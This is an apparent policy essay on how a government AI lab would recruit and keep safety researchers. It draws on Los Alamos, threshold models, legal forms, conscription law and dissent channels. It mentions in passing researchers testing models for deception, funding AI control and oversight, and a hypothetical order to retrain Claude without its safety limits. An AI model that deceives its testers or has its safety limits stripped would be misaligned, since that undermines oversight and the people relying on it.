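A researcher who doubts a private lab could move to a government, a nonprofit or another career. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving went from frontier labs to the British institute, but they moved early on and mainly because it offered a new way to influence policy. None of the people described above who resigned in protest is known to have gone to a public employer. Kokotajlo and Brundage chose nonprofits, Tom Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR, and Irving has now left government for a nonprofit. Coxon left the industry, as did the Anthropic researcher who wanted to write poetry.

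These cases include only people who made their reasons public, so they are not a fair sample. A researcher who leaves to join a government institute will probably need her old employer's cooperation to test its models, so she has good reason to leave quietly. The two governments concerned also offered only small institutes, one of which was unstable for most of 2026. The cases therefore show that researchers who want to speak freely usually choose nonprofits, but they are much weaker evidence about who would join a well-funded state lab.

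The doubts could even make safety researchers less willing to leave the companies. Some of Mills's sources expect labs to keep their best models for internal use and sell only products made with those models. Outside researchers would then have nothing recent to study, and a safety researcher who resigned would lose all access to the most dangerous systems. A government that wanted to hire such people might attract more of them with a legal right to examine unreleased models than with a higher salary.

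### When one move brings others

Researchers follow people they respect. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026. His AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed. Thirteen of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper have left DeepMind. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that more researchers than usual were starting their own organisations and "bringing some of their friends with them".

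Researchers have good reasons to follow colleagues to a lab. Able colleagues make them more productive, and a well-informed person's decision to join is evidence that the lab is worth joining. A group also brings unwritten knowledge. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites earlier research showing that companies acquire technical know-how by hiring engineers from employers that have it.

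The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978 how such choices can add up. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. Imagine that a state lab wants to hire from a pool of 100 senior safety researchers, and that they have these thresholds:

| Researchers | Will join if |
|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody else has joined |
| 15 | At least 10 others have joined |
| 40 | At least 20 others have joined |
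| 40 | At least 80 others have joined |

The first five join. The next 15 will join only once the lab has ten people, so it stays at five. If the director persuades five of the 15 to come early, perhaps with a signing bonus, the lab has ten. The other ten then join, which makes 20, and the next 40 follow. Recruitment stops at 60 because the last group is waiting for 80. The five who needed persuading would now stay without any special treatment.

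The same lab, with the same mission and ordinary salary, can therefore settle at either 5 or 60 researchers. Someone who visited when it had 5 would probably conclude that safety researchers dislike working for the state. The result is also fragile, because if the second group had 14 members instead of 15, recruitment would stop at 19, one short of the 20 needed to bring in the next 40. Nobody can observe thresholds that precisely, so a confident forecast of how many researchers would join a state lab deserves little trust.

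Respected researchers have more influence than others on whether their peers join a lab. If the others gave a famous researcher the weight of five colleagues, hiring that person alone would take the lab from five to the equivalent of ten and start the same chain. This is an argument for spending heavily on a few early recruits, even if equal pay would be fairer. A director could also make offers that take effect only if 20 others accept. All 60 could then accept without the risk that few others would join.

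OpenAI's staff used a similar method when the board dismissed Altman in 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Each could sign knowing that hundreds of others had, and none of them had to leave once Altman returned. Their motives were mixed, because a sale of employees' shares also depended on the outcome.

Evidence that safety researchers follow one another is weaker. Colleagues who leave in the same month may all be reacting to the same event, and Kokotajlo described the 2024 departures from OpenAI as people giving up individually. Hubinger and Marks publicly supported Coxon's resignation, and public attention to AI risk surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks), but both men stayed at Anthropic.

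Some researchers might instead hold back once 20 good people had joined, like the free-riders in Francois's model. Peer effects should outweigh this free-riding where researchers need one another, as in a large testing programme, but not where a single careful person can do the job.

The safety community's opinion of Anthropic may also affect where researchers choose to work. By late November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the company was in an acrimonious split with the movement that helped create it. For years, safety researchers who joined Anthropic could expect their friends to approve. If those friends no longer do, a rival employer needs fewer early recruits to look like the respectable choice, which could help a nonprofit as easily as a state lab.

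## How the form of a state lab would change who joins and who can leave

A researcher thinking of following her friends to a state lab would first want to know what kind of employer it was. A government could set up an agency staffed by civil servants, pay a contractor to run a laboratory, take over a company, merge several labs or form a partnership with them. Her pay, her freedoms and her ability to leave would depend on which form the government chose.

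### Five forms

No American or British frontier lab of any of these kinds exists, so the table gives predictions.

| Form | Likely mission | Freedom over pay | Who needs a clearance | Publication | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency of civil servants | What its founders wanted, until a new director arrives | Little, unless Congress exempts it from the General Schedule | Staff on classified work | Fairly open, but the director can stop it | High |
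| Laboratory run by a contractor | The sponsoring department's, softened by the contractor's habits | Moderate | Nearly everyone in weapons work, few people in open science | Open for basic science, reviewed for the rest | Moderate |
| Company taken over with its staff | The company's at first, then the government's | Depends on the takeover law | People who already work there | Probably tighter than before | High |
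| Several labs merged | One compromise, probably leaning towards winning a race | Broad, with little reason to use it | Most staff | Very little | Very high |
| Public-private partnership | The company's, adjusted to suit the contract | Broad | Staff on government work | The company's rules plus the contract's | Lower, unless the government is the main customer |

An agency is the least protected against a change of mission, because ministers or the president choose its head. It also starts with the lowest pay, though Congress could change that. Financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission already set their own pay scales, which are higher than the General Schedule but far below a frontier lab's.

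The government owns and funds a contractor-run laboratory, while a university, company or nonprofit employs the staff. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. Their researchers are not civil servants, so the General Schedule doesn't apply to them. The law caps how much of each salary the government will reimburse, but the cap has been above $600,000 in recent years, and agency heads can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. The laboratories pay most people far less than that, but one could offer a senior safety researcher three times the top General Schedule salary, or about half of what a mid-career researcher earns at Anthropic, without a new law.

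The contractor also separates the staff from politicians. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory by itself from 1943 to 2006, under twelve presidents. But all twelve wanted nuclear weapons, so the arrangement was never tested under a president who disliked the laboratory's purpose. A department unhappy with a director can pressure the contractor or give the contract to somebody else.

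In a partnership, the researcher might keep her employer, shares and workplace. Belfield thinks a partnership is more likely than nationalisation, because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet fierce legal and political resistance. A government would also want the companies' willing help. Belfield ranks a partnership between America and its allies above a purely national project on safety and peacefulness, but below it on security. These rankings are one person's judgement, but a researcher who shared them and feared a race would find the allied project a better mission match.

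Most of the experts Harris and Harris consulted, including some officials, doubted that a government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris propose that the Energy Department supervise it, that private investors be allowed to earn a return on the models, and that the government pay directly for security, AI control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Public money would then fund the safety researchers, while private money funded the colleagues whose models they tested. No executive could cut the safety team's budget to speed up a release, but if government pay rules applied, the safety researchers might earn a fraction of what those colleagues did.

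Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note from an AI research group, also has companies do the development. It suggests that the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project and that bringing in other countries would help recruit them. Changing what the models are trained to value would take a two-thirds majority and the consent of two thirds of the founding countries, so a new American president could not do it alone. But members would ban frontier training outside the project, so a researcher who disliked the project would have no other frontier lab to join.

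### How Los Alamos found its scientists

General Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, intended to make the scientists at Los Alamos army officers, and Oppenheimer at first agreed. The physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi warned Oppenheimer that good people would refuse to come, because scientists cannot argue freely with someone who outranks them. In February 1943 Groves gave way and let the laboratory start as a civilian one, with a plan to put it under military rules later, which never happened. Bacher joined on the condition that his letter of acceptance would become his resignation on the day the laboratory turned military. Rabi gave advice but never moved there.

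The University of California employed the scientists as civilians under a contract with the army. It paid them and bought their equipment, although its officials at first knew very little about the laboratory's purpose. Scientists earned roughly what their universities had paid them, so hardly anybody went for the money. Working for a university spared them from military rank, but they had less freedom than they would have had at a university, because the army controlled the fences and read their mail.

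Oppenheimer recruited by travelling from campus to campus in early 1943, and he could tell people little until they had agreed to come. Many of the best physicists were already working on radar, so he was competing with other war work. Sometimes he could hire a whole group, such as Robert Wilson's team at Princeton, which moved to Los Alamos almost intact after the government dropped its method of separating uranium. Oppenheimer later recalled that many scientists were disturbed by the prospect of disappearing into the desert for an unknown time, under half-military control. They came because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first, because the physics was exciting, and because people they admired were going.

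A state AI lab could copy the contract and the personal visits used for Los Alamos, but it could not easily recreate the wartime conditions that made almost any scientist willing to do government work of some kind. In 1943 the alternative to Los Alamos was another wartime laboratory or a professor's salary. Today the alternative to a state lab is a company that pays more than a million dollars a year and may also claim to be protecting the world.

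### Why Rotblat left and most stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos from Liverpool in early 1944, believing that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. At a dinner that March, Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this was a betrayal of an ally, as thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany (Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*).

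He told an interviewer, in a transcript held at the National Security Archive, that he kept working despite being very unhappy about it because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat left the project because the circumstances that had made its mission worthwhile to him no longer existed, even though no new government had changed the mission. Staff at a state AI lab founded to beat a rival country could leave for the same reason if they learned that the rival was years behind or had stopped.

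Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he gives several reasons why they stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their doubts until peace came. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most, in his view, had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. Rotblat was writing from memory and had left the project himself, so his account may be unkind to those who stayed, but the CERN Courier also reports that few people at the laboratory questioned whether they should carry on.

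Leaving was complicated even for someone with a university to return to. The laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to fly home, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the bomb's secrets. It included dated conversations that Rotblat could easily disprove, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed that Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

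Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. But the laboratory could have hidden any other such resignation behind a similar story. The order of silence also meant that colleagues who shared his doubts could not learn that he had acted on them. Researchers often wait for others to act first, so a state lab that hid why its staff resigned would lose fewer people.

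Other scientists stayed on the project and argued about how the bomb should be used. At its Chicago laboratory, a committee led by James Franck advised against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan, and Leo Szilard organised a petition to the president. A panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but the physicists had no vote. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the government set up the panel partly to appease worried scientists.

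### Hiring people and inheriting them

Suppose a researcher's present job is worth $1.2 million a year to her, counting pay, mission and working conditions. Changing jobs would mean abandoning projects and losing colleagues, a loss she values at $100,000 a year. To hire her, a new state lab has to offer a job worth $1.3 million. Suppose instead that the government takes over her present lab and a rival offers her a job worth $1.2 million. The government can keep her as long as her old job is still worth at least $1.1 million. A takeover therefore lets the government employ her in a job worth $200,000 a year less to her than a new lab would have to offer, entirely because changing jobs would be a loss to her. This advantage is valuable but would not make up for cutting her pay to civil-service levels.

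The disadvantage of a takeover is that the staff chose to work for a different employer. Objectors wouldn't apply to a new lab, but a takeover brings them in with everyone else. Suppose 100 researchers at a company each receive a bonus of 0.15 for success, and half of them value the government's success at 0.3 while the other half value it at −0.1. If all of them stay, the first half supply an effort of 0.45 each and the second half 0.05. The government would then be paying 100 people for a combined effort of 25, while a new lab that hired only the willing 50 would get 22.5.

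The effect of inertia also fades as the original staff leave. If 15% of those remaining leave each year, only 52% of the original staff are left after four years. The lab then depends more and more on people who knew they were joining a state employer, so it has to attract newcomers anyway.

How the government handled employees' shares would matter as much as the salary. If it bought Anthropic at the November offer price, many of its new staff would be rich enough to quit. If it followed Ackerman's plan and paid nothing, it would be asking people to work hard for an employer that had just taken their savings. It could instead pay in instalments to staff who stayed, much as companies do now, but some people would then stay only for the money.

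Under security rules, the government would also inherit people it could not clear. On the earlier assumptions about citizenship and vetting, only about a third of an inherited team could move to classified work. Harris and Harris accept that a national project would have to make hard choices about the rest. They suggest an executive order that would protect labs from wrongful dismissal lawsuits when they fire people on the basis of background checks. The order would make the takeover more secure, but it would also give every foreign researcher a reason to look for another job beforehand.

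### What American law could make people do

The government has more power over AI companies than over the people who work for them. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Act clearly lets the government have its orders filled first when a company already sells the product. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act can make a company create a new product. An order to retrain Claude without its safety limits would look like a demand for a new product, and it might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

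None of these powers applies to individual employees. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* excludes "contracts of employment" from the Act's power to compel contracts. The government might therefore order Anthropic to retrain Claude, but it could not use this power to stop the researchers who knew how from resigning. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* provides for the government to take possession when a firm refuses certain defence orders, which would give it the buildings and computers but not the people. The Defense Production Act was due to lapse in September 2026, but President Trump was still turning to it in October to raise fuel production (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026)).

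The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, also bans involuntary servitude. Courts may award damages against someone who breaks an employment contract, but they do not order her back to work. Military conscription is the main exception, because the Supreme Court held in 1918 that a draft does not violate the amendment. The government's authority to draft people ended in 1973, so Congress would have to restore it. The government could then select people by skill, which has some precedent. During the Second World War, the army sent more than a thousand drafted men with technical training to Los Alamos.

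Conscription would be a poor way to get safety research. A drafted researcher would have to turn up, but nobody could easily tell whether her tests for deception were thorough. In Besley and Ghatak's model, she would supply no effort if she had no bonus and didn't believe in the mission.

The government could still make leaving unpleasant. A researcher on an ordinary skilled-worker visa usually has 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor or leave the country. California doesn't enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, but Congress could override that rule for a national project.

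A lab's legal form matters most when staff act together. Federal employees may not strike, but employees of a private contractor generally can. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking. Researchers at an agency could each resign lawfully, but if hundreds threatened to resign on the same day unless the director cancelled a release, the government might argue that they were striking illegally.

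### When there is only one frontier employer

Merging the labs would somewhat reduce staff effort even if nobody lost an outside offer, because one compromise mission suits fewer people than several distinct ones. The merger would have a larger effect on bargaining.

Economists call an employer that faces little competition for workers a monopsonist. Let v be what one more researcher is worth to it, and let ε be the percentage by which its staff grows when it raises pay by 1%. To attract one more person, it has to raise pay slightly for everybody. An extra researcher therefore costs it her wage, w, plus w/ε in raises for her colleagues. It stops hiring when w + w/ε = v, which gives

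w = v × ε / (1 + ε).

Suppose a researcher is worth $1.2 million to her employer. When rivals compete hard, a small raise brings in many people, so ε is high. If ε is 9, she earns $1.08 million. If ε falls to 2, about the figure in the Mexican recruitment experiment, she earns $800,000. Trading firms and ordinary software companies would still hire her, which limits the drop in her pay, but none of them could offer her a frontier model to study.

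A government spending tens of billions of dollars on computers has little need to save $400,000 on a researcher. It is more likely to use its position to impose conditions, such as a remote site, searches of her phone or a ban on publishing. A lab without rivals can impose these without the extra pay that a lab with rivals has to offer.

A single project would also appeal to people who worry about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could set one threshold for pausing work without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. A researcher who left a private lab because of the race might value the project's success more than that of any competing company.

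Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competition sometimes makes labs safer, since rivals examine one another's models and publish safety work to look responsible. With a single project, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. A government could design checks to replace those that competition provides, but it could also abandon them once the project was powerful and nobody could overtake it. Forethought concludes that centralising is probably harmful, mainly because it concentrates power, but stresses how uncertain this is.

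### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Managers listen to complaints partly because the person complaining might leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most about quality go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. OpenAI may be an example, since so many of its safety staff left for Anthropic or nonprofits.

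When there is only one frontier employer, very few researchers leave, so outsiders lose most of the warning that departures give them. Suppose that 10% of contented researchers and 50% of unhappy ones leave each year when rivals are hiring, but only 5% and 10% leave when the project is the only frontier employer.

| | 30% of staff are unhappy | 60% of staff are unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are hiring | 22% leave in a year | 34% leave in a year |
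| Only one frontier employer | 6.5% leave in a year | 8% leave in a year |

In the first case, when unhappiness doubles, departures rise enough that any minister would notice. In the second, the same doubling raises departures by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and a director could still truthfully tell Congress that staff turnover was the lowest in the industry's history.

Hirschman also noticed that some people stay longer as things get worse, because leaving would not protect them from the consequences. A parent who takes a child out of a failing public school still has to live among its graduates. Likewise, a researcher who resigns from a careless lab is in as much danger from its models as before, and she can no longer do anything about them. She may conclude that the worse the lab becomes, the more important it is to stay. Hirschman thought that officials who opposed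 the Vietnam War had reasoned this way, and that the Johnson administration had tamed them by making them official dissenters, whom everybody heard politely and ignored.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff made a credible threat to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had offered him a new AI research group, and the staff wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for every OpenAI employee. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a board member to dismiss Altman. If the board had refused to resign, OpenAI could have kept its models but lost almost all its staff.

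Without Microsoft's offer, the letter would have been only a petition, and the board might have expected most of the signers to complain and return to work, since few other employers could have taken 700 people at once and given them enough computing power. Staff of a merged national project would always be in that position. Petitions at Google in 2026 did not stop its contract with the Pentagon, even though rival labs were hiring, so a petition to a lone employer would probably achieve less.

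The letter suggests that staff power does not always make labs safer. It led to the return of a chief executive and the departure of three board members who had focused on the dangers of AGI. A strong threat to leave helps staff get what most of them want, and most staff at a frontier lab are not safety researchers.

Staff of a single project would still have some power. If 20 senior researchers refused to approve a model, the project would have no rival from which to hire replacements. Those who had made fortunes at a private lab could also afford to stop working altogether. But only the few people the project could not do without would have this power, so a junior researcher who found a problem would not.

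### Giving staff other ways to object

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that has to settle disputes as well as record them. It follows a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator of nuclear safety. Three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, review the objection, and the objector can appeal. At a state lab, a colleague could present the case to keep the objector anonymous, but this would be hard if only four people had run the test. Fear of retaliation has deterred people from using existing channels, and it is unclear whether whistleblower law covers them. Congress would have to extend protection explicitly to contractors' staff as well as civil servants.

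The same plan lets any technical employee halt a training run immediately, as workers on Toyota's production lines can stop the line when they see a fault. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The power to halt a run makes up for staff being unable to leave better than a complaints procedure does, because a junior researcher can impose a delay without persuading anyone first. However, a spy or saboteur could use the same power. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and a separate team decides quickly, but that leaves the decision to people who may be under pressure to continue.

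A board of technical experts would make the final decision, and Congress would give it binding power over new training runs and the use of new models inside the project. The most consequential decisions would need a supermajority. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, no more than three from the same party, and the Senate must confirm them. But the Energy Department only has to respond to that board's recommendations and can reject them. Staff would have a reason to bring their evidence to the AI board because its orders would bind the project.

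The independence of such a board would depend on its members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose structure was meant to prevent such dismissals. Choosing members would also be harder than in nuclear safety, because researchers disagree about who counts as an expert on catastrophic risks from AI. A president could fill the board with accomplished computer scientists who think these risks are imaginary and still satisfy the law.

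Congress could also write the lab's mission into law, so that a new director could not drop it. In the earlier example of a researcher who foresees a change of mission, a statute that cut the chance of that change from 50% to 20% would raise the expected value of success to her from 0.20 to 0.26, and her effort from 0.40 to 0.43. The gain is small because such laws are vague. A director who released a model after a week of testing could claim to be developing AI safely, and a court would be reluctant to disagree. A statute works better when it separates conflicting missions. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split those jobs in 1974. A state lab that had to win a race and judge whether its own models were safe would face the same conflict.

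Independent institutes could restore some of researchers' ability to leave. Hastings-Woodhouse names METR, Redwood Research, FAR AI and the government's own testing centre as places to find experts for the board, and they could also employ researchers who left the project. When a researcher has no good alternative, a merged project with a compromise mission pays her a bonus of 0.15 and gets an effort of 0.405. Her job is then worth 0.082 to her, so an institute's offer worth less than that would change nothing. If the offer were worth 0.125, the project would have to raise her bonus to 0.245 to keep her, and her effort would rise to 0.5. The project's expected gain would fall only from 0.164 to 0.155, so a government could support a decent alternative employer with little loss to its own lab.

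The institutes would have to be good enough to remain an alternative to the project, though. They would have little to evaluate without access to the project's models, and the project could refuse access to an institute that hired its critics. They could no longer rely on companies to commission tests or on those companies' wealthy staff to make donations. The project might also hire the institutes' best people in its first month. To preserve the alternative, Congress would have to give the institutes their own budget, their own computers and a legal right to examine the project's models, and let their staff hold clearances that the project's director could not revoke.
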